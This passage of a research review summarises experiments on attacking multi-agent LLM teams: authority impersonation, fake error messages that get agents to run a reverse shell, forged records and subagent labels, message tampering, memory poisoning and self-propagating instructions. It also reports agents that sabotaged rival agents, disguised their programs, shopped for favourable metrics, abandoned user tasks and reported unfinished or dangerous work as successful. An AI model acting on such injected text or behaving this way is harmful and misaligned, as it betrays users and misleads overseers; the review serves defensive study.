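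In TAMAS, the impersonator is the user, who claims in the request to be someone important or to have such a person's approval. In one case, the user claims to be a doctor from the compliance board and asks the agents to remove all mention of an allergic reaction from a patient's diagnostic report. The manager agent passed the task to another agent, which reported that it had altered the records. The experiment shows that teams of agents often obey a user who claims authority, but it doesn't test whether a compromised agent could pass as another member of the team.

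It is also unclear how much the claim of authority contributed. Kavathekar and colleagues assume that well-aligned agents would refuse without it, but none of the six attacks tests this by including the same request without the claim. Direct prompt injection, which doesn't need the claim, did about as well as impersonation in two of the three AutoGen arrangements. These models might have carried out many of the requests no matter who made them. In another case, an agent flagged an order to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

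*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares how far language models conform to the same judgments when these are attributed to friends, human experts or other language models, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the advice. It concludes that models conform more to human experts than to other models. This supports the idea that a claimed position can sway a model, although the experiments concern judgments and not harmful actions.

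The results for colluding agents depend heavily on how success is defined. The attack counted as successful only if both agents used their harmful tools. With GPT-4o in Round Robin, both agents did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. The second figure is more relevant to an operator who is concerned about any harmful action.

### Requests from another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to make an agent install malware on the computer it runs on. They tested 18 models, all available by July 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several developers of open models.

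In the first set-up, a user sent the harmful command directly to an agent that could run commands. In the second, an innocent user asked such an agent a question, and the agent consulted a document that had the command hidden in it. The third set-up used two agents. One read the document but could not run commands, so it asked the other to run the command.

| Where the command came from | Models that installed the malware |
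|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The 100% figure is the share of models classified as vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each, and one success was enough to classify a model as vulnerable. If attempts were independent, a model that obeyed 10% of the time would have an 85% chance of being classified as vulnerable within 18 attempts.

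The comparison between sources also rests on very few models. Fifteen of the 18 failed all three tests, so their results are not evidence that a request from an agent is more dangerous than the alternatives. Of the other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the poisoned document, while Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct request. Results for individual prompts support the conclusion somewhat better. The most effective prompt sent through another agent worked every time, while the most effective one in a poisoned document worked 78% of the time.

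However, two other things changed along with the sender. The second agent's sole job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and the command reached that agent without the manipulative text that surrounded it in the document. A model might reject a suspicious passage in a document but accept a bare command from anyone once its developer has told it that its job is to run commands. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a human user send the same bare command to the same agent.

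The document had deceived the agent that made the request, and the agent passed the command on under its own name, so it was not an impostor either. The harmful command arrived as delegated work, which makes the experiment most relevant to requests made in a teammate's normal manner.

In one follow-up, the extra agent made the system safer. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that should only check whether another computer responds. All three could be made to misuse the tool when a user or document supplied the command, but none did when the command came through another agent, because the second agent picked out the computer's address and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack worked on all three again. The receiving agent's capabilities seem to matter at least as much as whom it trusts.

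### False labels on subagents

An orchestrator often chooses among subagents by reading short descriptions of them, which an attacker can falsify. Researchers have also forged such descriptions in protocols that agents use to find one another. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the descriptions matter, using eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three software environments. They collected 27,826 valid runs.

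In each task, the orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to authorise a subagent to do so. Subagents had labels showing whether they came from the orchestrator's own model family, but some of these labels were false.

The orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on which action the team carried out. The risky response determined that action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

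Mao and colleagues attribute the shift to the labels alone. But in the paired examples they present, the available subagents change along with the label, so part of the shift may come from the change in subagents.

When at least one other subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72% of cases on average, and in 49% with GPT-5.6 Sol in one of the environments. Another language model scored these runs, and it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on this measure.

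In a test with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, harm scores were higher in all three environments when the labels were authenticated, though the increase was negligible in one. Authentication confirms which model a subagent runs on, but the subagent can still have a harmful goal. Mao and colleagues suggest that proving the label genuine made it more persuasive.

### Rewriting messages between honest agents

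An attacker can also impersonate an agent without controlling any. In the experiments in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker intercepts and changes messages on their way to one honest agent, the victim. The attacker uses its own language model to read the intercepted messages, judge how well its previous attempt worked and write the next one. It cannot interfere with the other agents, their tools or the messages between them.

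This attacker is weaker than one who has compromised an agent in the system. The attacker controls what the victim reads, but the victim keeps its instructions and does only what its role allows. He and colleagues point out that an agent that only analyses requirements cannot insert malicious code into the finished program, so the attacker must get it to mislead an agent that can. An attacker who has compromised the tester, by contrast, can use its tools and write to the task log directly.

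The remedies also differ, because signatures can expose a message altered in transit but not a lie from a compromised sender. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a scheme that sends copies of a message by several routes and accepts the version that most routes deliver. A compromised sender would send the same false message by every route, so all the copies would match.

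He and colleagues tested their attack on teams of three to six GPT-4o agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel. In one version, the attacker tried to make the team refuse its task, and succeeded in 64% to 99% of cases. In the other, the attacker tried to make the team produce a specific result. For programming tasks, this was code with an unrequested function that scans file names on the user's computer. For multiple-choice questions, it was the letter four places after the correct one in the alphabet.

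The attack that inserted a hidden function into the code succeeded in 73% to 99% of cases, while the attack that changed the answer letter succeeded in 41% to 93%. He et al. suggest that the extra function is less noticeable because the requested code still works. The altered answers should have been very easy to spot, since the questions have four options and the shifted letter is never one of them.

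The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's position. In a team where three agents discuss a question in a fixed order, the attack led the team to the wrong letter in 44% of cases when the attacker changed messages to the second speaker, and in 95% when it changed messages to the last. This agrees with the earlier evidence from *Shadows in the Code* that late access to the product matters more than an agent's role. More persuasive wording also helped the attacker. In another arrangement, success rose from 20% to 41% as the researchers added claims of expertise, evidence and a more insistent tone to the attacker's messages. An attacker already using a colleague's name can therefore gain more by also imitating authority.

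The attack also succeeded in at least 76% of cases on MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain of agents, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it never worked through the chief executive or product officer agents, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases through the technology officer or programmer agents. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its fixed goals and outputs for each phase, though these did not protect the agents involved in writing the code.

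Lun et al. repeated the attack in October 2026 with Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt it from the written description because He et al. had not published their code.

| Team without a defence | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Programming | 90% and 100% on two benchmarks |
| AutoGen, Gemma 4 | Programming | 100% in every arrangement |
| AutoGen, Gemma 4 | Multiple choice | 60% on average |
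| Camel, Gemma 4 | Programming | 37% and 28% on average on two benchmarks |
| Camel, Gemma 4 | Multiple choice | 1.4% to 90%, depending on the arrangement |

The weakness thus persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. He and colleagues had found average success rates of about 90% for the hidden function in Camel. The lower figures in the repeat could reflect the newer model, the rebuilt attack or the different success condition, which counted any final output that the tampering had made incorrect. Lun and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a team's structure and its resistance, which undermines the original experiments' conclusion that simple chains are the most vulnerable and that richer discussion gives more protection.

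*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) trains a model to plan its changes to messages over several rounds, so that each message takes a small step towards the attacker's goal and attracts less attention.

The attacker in these experiments must be able to intercept messages. If the agents run on a single computer, the attacker may be unable to do so without having already broken into the software that connects them. The risk is greater when agents run on different servers. Lun and colleagues consider agents that communicate through an outside company's gateway. Encryption protects the connection to the gateway, but the gateway decrypts each message to pass it on, so anyone who controls it can read and change the text.

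### Insiders who behave like good colleagues

A compromised agent may not need to claim a false name or rank. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), the malicious agent keeps its assigned role in the discussion while lowering the team's accuracy or wasting its resources. The attack succeeds only if the agent's messages sound normal and fit that role. This makes the test harder for a defender than one in which a Byzantine agent returns obvious nonsense.

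Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an insider that used only persuasive language and took no harmful action itself. It never succeeded with any model, field or arrangement. They suggest that current agents are fairly robust to persuasion alone, but this conflicts with the experiments in which lying agents changed others' answers through discussion, and with the effect of persuasive wording on rewritten messages. The results may differ because getting an agent to accept a plausible wrong answer is probably easier than persuading it to use a harmful tool. The insider may also have failed more because it was a weak persuader than because the other agents were hard to persuade.

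*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) finds that models make poor use of their peers' past records when deciding how much to trust them. They rely on superficial cues in the current conversation and follow their peers' opinions even when these contradict their own knowledge. An insider with a bad record could therefore regain influence by sounding competent in the next message.

Some insider attacks can look like ordinary failures of teamwork. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) studies an agent that appears cooperative while it tries to prevent the group from reaching agreement. It encourages hesitation and emphasises the other agents' disagreements. Berdoz and colleagues found that groups of honest agents failed to reach valid agreement in more than half of their runs, so a deadlock on its own would be weak evidence of sabotage.

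An insider can build up a good record as part of the attack. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a malicious agent contributes correctly to a debate about the current task, but its response also contains false information about a question that the team will face later. The team stores the exchange in shared memory as an example of successful work, and honest agents retrieve it when the later question comes up. The malicious agent only has to be allowed to take part in discussions and needs no direct access to the memory. In experiments with two models and three sets of questions, the planted information influenced the honest agents' later answers. Because the original task ended correctly, checking its outcome would not expose the attack.

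## Experiments on fabricated state

If the deployer in the refund team reran every test before publishing, the team would have little use for a tester. Delegation saves work only if agents accept some reports without checking them, and often they cannot check them. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that each agent keeps its own context and sees only part of the state of the task and the team. It learns the rest from messages and from records that other agents have written.

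*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) divides what agents tell each other into data and metadata. Data is the content of the work, such as the refund form's code. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as error messages, progress notes and completion reports, and it helps determine what happens next. In the test workflow of *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, a coordinator chooses the next agent based on the shared memory, the type of task and which steps are complete.

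False data can make the product wrong, while false metadata can change which agent acts and with what permissions. If the tester misstates the maximum refund, the form will contain the wrong limit. If the tester reports that the tests start only with the deployer's credentials, the planner may tell the deployer to run them, even though nobody has changed the code. Both kinds of information reach a language model as text, and Triedman and colleagues argue that models cannot distinguish between them.

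### A false error message

In Triedman and colleagues' attack, every agent is honest, and the attacker controls only a file or web page that the user asks the agents to read. In the simplest version, the orchestrator sends the request to an agent that can read files but cannot run programs. The file contains a fake error message stating that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. The reading agent reports this message as the result of its attempt. The orchestrator treats the step as failed and follows the suggested fix by calling the agent that can run code, which then runs the attacker's program.

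The reading agent has become a confused deputy, because the orchestrator receives the attacker's demand as a status report from another agent. The orchestrator is also working as designed when it responds to an error by trying something else.

The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with as few changes to the default settings as possible. In AutoGen they used Magentic-One, Selector and Round Robin. Unlike Magentic-One's orchestrator, Selector's does not keep a task ledger. The attacker's program was a reverse shell, which gives an outsider control of the computer. An attack counted as successful if the team of agents reached the point of running the program.

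In the main test, a web page led the team of agents to download a file and then open it. The researchers combined each of three false error messages with each of two wordings of the user's request. They planned ten attempts per combination, or 60 for each model in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
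| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the arrangement. The plain averages of the rates in the table are higher, at 49% to 77%. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini in Round Robin.

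Round Robin also has the highest plain average, which is unexpected if the attack works by misdirecting the orchestrator, because its agents take turns in a fixed order. The agent that runs code gets its turn anyway, so the attack only requires that this agent treats the error message as real. Whether an agent accepts a reported error may therefore matter more than which agent goes next.

For comparison, three prompt injection templates from earlier research succeeded in 0% to 1% of attempts. When the user asked directly for a reverse shell, GPT-4o never ran one and GPT-4o-mini did so 6% of the time. The two Gemini models complied in 37% and 41% of cases and never refused. GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of cases when the request took the form of an error, compared with none when the user asked directly.

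The near-zero rate for the older templates is weaker evidence than it looks. Kavathekar and colleagues had far more success in AutoGen with instructions hidden in tool output, though they used simulated tools and a different set of models. The false error message also contains instructions, so it is arguably a prompt injection itself, disguised as the remedy for a failed step. The researchers did not test a single agent with all the tools on the same page, so the experiment does not show how much the division of labour contributed.

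The attack's success depended heavily on how it reached the system. When the user asked about a file already on the computer, the average success rate was 67% to 77% in AutoGen but 3% in MetaGPT. A single web page containing both the false error and the program worked in 19% to 22% of attempts in AutoGen, and a screenshot of the page that led to the download worked in 27% to 36%.

### How one team talked itself past its own caution

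In one CrewAI run, the user asked what a text file contained. The manager passed the question to a file explorer, which opened the file and received the false error. The code executor noted that running an unknown file could be a security risk. It simulated the job instead, making up harmless file contents, running those and reporting the output.

That output did not answer the user's question. The code executor returned to the original file and received the same false error, and the manager then told it to run the file. The team could not find the file on its first attempt, but it kept trying and eventually opened the reverse shell. One agent had recognised the danger, but the task still counted as unfinished, and the only suggested fix came from the attacker.

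In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but still reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator acted on this metadata rather than the warnings in the code, and told the agent to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote a reverse shell itself. It labelled the code as dangerous and said nobody should execute it, but the code executor ran it.

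### Forged records and newer models

Those four models are now old. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested newer ones in two commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They used forged records and wrong answers, so their results do not show whether a false error message would still get current models to run malware.

Researchers wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed a treaty, and stored a genuine record of each among other files. They then added forged documents that supported a different answer. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

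In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and could delegate the search to the smaller Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery. The "expert note" is an annotation signed by a senior archivist, and the "combined" forgery adds a correction notice and several documents that repeat the false claim.

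| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |

This experiment includes a single-agent comparison, which most evaluations of multi-agent systems lack. Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so delegation alone does not explain the harm seen with a weaker reader. Much of the weaker reader's error carried over to the team, but the team made fewer mistakes than that reader did alone in all three cases where the two were compared.

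The strong models were sometimes misled even when they read the files themselves. A correction notice alone misled GPT-5.6 Sol on 172 of 180 facts and Opus 5 on 31. Wang and Mannby's headline figure of two errors in 1,080 direct readings excludes these cases. When the researchers removed both flaws from the correction notice, each product accepted it at least 173 times out of 180, whether or not the strong model delegated. However, models in every set-up tested resisted an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers. The successful forgeries looked like records and contained no instructions.

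Claude Code lets researchers read what the subagent told the orchestrator. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance all 180 times. Haiku's summaries mentioned the problem only 96 times. Opus then gave the false answer in 64% of cases where the summary omitted the warning and 22% of cases where the summary included it. The lost warning probably explains some of the false answers, but not all of them. With the expert note, the researchers found no clear link between omitted warnings and false answers.

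Wang and Mannby suspect that delegation also removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it did the search itself and 3.2 when it delegated. But they had taken away its file tools when it delegated, so it could not open the record, as it could in ordinary use. The attack also did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search.

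### One liar among four scouts

A listener is more likely to detect a false report if other sources contradict it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of how well Claude models use such contradictions. In each episode, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot observe. It relies on four scripted scouts that report on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. The listener receives no warning that a source might be unreliable.

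Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts reveal who is lying.

Suppose three honest scouts report that traffic on a road moves at 50 km/h, and a fourth scout lies and reports 10. The average is 40, so a listener that trusts everyone would choose another road where traffic moves at 45. A listener that has identified the liar would correctly choose the first road.

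As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right routing decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally recovered more of the gap between the two policies, and Anthropic found the same ordering in its other scenarios.

These conditions favour the listener because the scouts' reports overlap, only one scout lies, and that scout does not adapt when the listener stops believing it. The refund team has only one tester, so even a listener with perfect judgement would have nothing to compare a false "passed" with. A liar could also build up trust before lying to influence the one decision that matters.

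Making agents more suspicious would not necessarily help. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A model that learned to dismiss any report that contradicted the majority would do better against the lying scout but worse on this test.

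### Three agents with conflicting goals

The scouts lied because Anthropic had scripted one of them to. In a companion test, agents produced false state although nobody had compromised them or told them to deceive. Three copies of the same model were each told to convert one Python program, running on a shared server, into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

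All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own programs as another agent's. One agent, running on Opus 4.6, planned to make its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" in health checks. The TypeScript agent's monitoring program, which shut down rivals, would then mistake the Rust program for the TypeScript agent's own. An agent running on Opus 4.8 planned to disguise a script that killed rival programs as a system health monitor.

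The false health report was metadata meant for ordinary software, so replacing a language model with a fixed program does not help if that program also relies on what a service reports about itself.

Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

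Some truces were less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent won by force and then reversed the lockout. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold performance contests between the three languages. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

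The test gives little indication of how often such conflicts happen, because Anthropic gave the agents incompatible orders and enough power to lock each other out. But it does show that a false report is poor evidence of an attack. Agents on live servers have also reported unfinished tasks as complete, again without an attacker telling them to.

### How a false entry gets into shared memory

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps by which a memory entry reaches another agent. An agent writes the entry, often as a lesson from a finished task. The system then promotes it from the agent's private memory to shared memory. A search retrieves it when a later task looks similar, and another agent uses it. An attacker can place an entry directly in a memory store it can reach, or say something in conversation that the system later saves as experience.

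The entry can therefore influence an agent that never exchanged a message with the entry's author. A monitor that checks only messages between agents would miss this influence.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* studies an insider that plants false guidance in the record of a successful task. It measures three of these stages: storage, retrieval and use. In the main experiment, three GPT-5.4 nano agents discussed each question for two rounds and then voted. The team answered ten questions before the target question, and the insider could plant its guidance in up to three of them. Agents saw the three most similar records from shared memory before they began.

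The researchers used 100 target questions from each of three sets: MMLU-Pro (questions that require reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). They counted an attack as successful if the team gave the insider's chosen wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the result for each stage as a share of the cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying the three shares gives the overall rate.

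| Question set | Stored | Retrieved | Adopted | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 98.8% | 86.6% | 38.0% | 32.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 100% | 96.4% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| MedMCQA | 98.5% | 100% | 80.3% | 79.1% |

Storage and retrieval hardly slowed the attack down. It failed mostly on reasoning questions, where agents could work out the answer for themselves.

The researchers then separated the effect of the stored entry from that of the insider's arguments.

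| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider makes the false claim directly, nothing planted | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Planted entry, insider absent from the later task | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Planted entry, insider points it out | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim was far more persuasive when presented as a record of past success than as one agent's opinion. In one medical case, the correct answer was that a drug was a problem for patients with heart disease. An honest agent acknowledged this but still chose the answer in the stored guidance.

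G-Memory, a more selective memory system, reduced the attacks' overall success rate to between 22% and 40%, mainly because it retrieved the planted record less often. With the simpler memory, an auditing agent that read the conversations afterwards also reduced the success rate, but 46% of attacks on TruthfulQA and 67% on MedMCQA still succeeded undetected by the auditor.

The attacker had a large advantage because it knew the target question in advance and could choose similar questions to plant its guidance in. The simpler memory stored a record only if the team's answer matched the answer key. Real teams seldom have an answer key, so their memories would probably contain more honest mistakes and might deserve less trust. The researchers ran each condition once, though a second model, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same overall pattern.

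### What readers do with a false entry

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the last step more closely in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents worked with a shared store for six rounds, and another agent then answered a question using only its contents. The researchers repeated this with Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Claude Opus 5.

When the store contained one false claim and no competing true one, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever model it used. This high rate is less damning because the reader had no other source. When the store was empty, the reader declined to answer all 1,551 times, so it was not inventing answers.

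The models differed more when a true entry appeared alongside the false one. The reader then mentioned the false value, alone or with the true one, in 60% of cases with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Opus 5. A true entry protected readers less as false entries accumulated. Readers gave only the false answer 42% of the time when there were three or more false entries and a single true one, compared with 15% when there was one of each.

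Repetition can make a false entry look confirmed. Agents read a claim in the store, restate it and write it back, so the claim appears to have several sources. When Li and colleagues stopped the Opus 5 agents from reading shared memory, the agents put forward about three quarters fewer claims, but the number of false entries written fell only from 28 to 27. In that test, rereading shared memory added agreement to existing falsehoods and created almost no new ones. Because the store accepted everything, the result does not show what the extra agreement would do in a system that admits claims by counting supporters.

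*AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, likewise finds that most agents trust retrieved memory and check it less carefully than new outside material. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception.

### How long a false entry lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked poisoned entries through five memory systems over many sessions. It studied the memory of a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, not a team's. The attacker could add text to one tool result in the first session and had no further contact with the agent. The planted entries were instructions, such as an invented user preference for forwarding invoices to an outside address.

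Four of the five systems stored some version of the poison in at least 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%, possibly because it extracts facts from a session and leaves out the rest. Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the text word for word, but its search returned only summarised facts, which left out the poison.

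The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After the researchers used another model to refine the text for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

Removing the original entry would often have left other poisoned entries in memory. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the system may save that session as a new poisoned entry. Before any refinement, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained poison included one of these later entries, compared with 37% to 63% with the refined text.

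Ordinary content already in memory gave some protection. In a harder test, the agent worked on mixed tasks, and its memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. It then carried out the attacker's aim in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta, one of the most vulnerable systems in the earlier test. But a low rate per task can add up. With the memory system Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of these longer runs.

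A store can also fill with false records without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tests an agent that reads from a store and adds its own conclusions to it. After the experiment starts, every new false record is an unintentional error based on what the agent has read, yet the share of false records can reach 99%. A detector for text planted by outsiders would find none among these new records.

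## Experiments on cascading failures

Experiments have shown three ways for a failure, such as a false entry in shared memory, to spread from one agent to others. Agents can repeat a false claim until it looks like general agreement. In the refund team, for example, the planner and the coder might both repeat the tester's false "passed". Agents can also copy an instruction and pass it on, so the coder might forward an instruction for every agent to skip a security check. Finally, agents can break a rule because other agents have broken it. The deployer might publish without approval after seeing its teammates ignore other approvals.

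### How a false claim becomes agreement

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of agents built with six frameworks, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the standing instructions of the first agent to work. They tracked how many agents adopted the claim, counting an agent if its output stated or relied on the claim, but not if the output rejected it.

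In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end, even in some teams with a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. The claim spread because agents reuse one another's output as context. A remark by one agent can become an assumption in the plan, then a line in the code, then a criterion for testing the code. A later agent then finds the claim in several places that all trace back to one remark, as happens with repeated entries in shared memory.

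Xie and colleagues fitted these results to a model much like the branching process, with an added probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. That probability was at most 2.5% in every arrangement, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. In a chain, where each agent hears from the one before, a contact passed the claim on 92% of the time. Where all the agents could read each other's messages, the figure was only 37%, but repeated exposure compensated for the lower rate. If contacts act independently, as the model assumes, an agent that hears the claim from five others has a 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%, chance of adopting it.

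Planting the false claim in an agent's standing instructions made it more likely to spread, because agents are supposed to trust those instructions. In a second experiment, the attacker could only add a message to the team's work. When the message stated the claim plainly, the claim reached the final product in at most 12% of runs in almost every combination of framework and task, and in 47% in the worst case. When the message presented it as company policy, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks. Presenting it as an urgent security fix worked in 77% to 100%. The attacks succeeded less often against CrewAI, in 32% to 52% of runs.

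The experiment tests the same content with and without a claim of authority, a comparison that the TAMAS benchmark lacked. The claim of authority accounted for most of the effect. But the content was a false statement about the task, so the result may not carry over to openly harmful requests.

Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to correct as work continues. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step and counted the rounds the error had already affected, which rose from 1.0 to 2.9 and then 3.9. That count would rise with delay even if late corrections succeeded as often as early ones.

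### Blocking a claim before others build on it

To stop such cascades, Xie and colleagues placed a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program holds the message back and prompts the sender to rewrite it. The fastest setting forwards all other claims labelled as unconfirmed, while the strictest setting checks each one against outside evidence.

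The researchers tested the program on three frameworks and compared it with other defences. The table gives averages over plain and disguised claims. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, so the number used gives a rough idea of the cost.

| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Product free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
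| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| A guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The improvement from 32% to 89% uses agents that review their own work as the baseline. In a separate test with no defence, only about 2% of products were free of the false claim. The last two defences score well in the first column mainly because they often stopped the team from finishing.

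In another test, the program looked for false claims without blocking them, and only 3% of products were free of the claim. Detecting a false claim therefore did almost nothing unless the program also kept it from the other agents. The defence was weaker in LangGraph, where the fastest setting protected 58% of products against claims disguised as company policy. The program could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose, which might not be available in real use.

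### Instructions that agents pass on

A false claim spreads as a side effect of agents' work, but an attacker can also write a message that includes an instruction to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the term "mind viruses" for ideas or goals that lead an agent to spread them to others. They developed such messages by having a language model rewrite them over several generations and keeping the versions that spread best.

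In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One agent had instructions to promote an idea and could only message the others. Each agent had 30 turns, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its private notes clearly promoted the idea at the end. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans.

The harmless ideas spread much more widely than the harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding tasks, wrote programs that copied the message into other files, and discussed how to "purge" agents that had not joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change a setting on the cloud service it was running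 on.

Much of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could message everyone. Far fewer agents became infected when it could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. The first setup shows that one agent can sway a team, but the second is a better test of whether the failure can cascade.

The other experiment tested longer chains. An infected agent met a new one, they talked for ten turns each, and both then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. If the new agent's files carried the message, that agent went on to meet others. Four of the messages each required an action: create an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly label the user's code, delete files from the user's home directory, or install software from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, at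 a rate that stayed roughly constant after a small initial drop.

Where an agent saved the message strongly affected how often it spread. Most infected agents (88%) added it to a file of standing instructions that the software loads whenever the agent starts. Those agents infected the next one in 55% of meetings. The others saved it in an ordinary file and did so in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never brought the message up.

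These figures give a success rate of about 50% per meeting. If each infected agent met only one other, a chain of ten successful infections would occur about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰). If each met more than two, the number of infected agents would tend to grow. The researchers started each new round of meetings with only the infected agents, so the constant rate in the experiment does not mean that any single chain is likely to be long.

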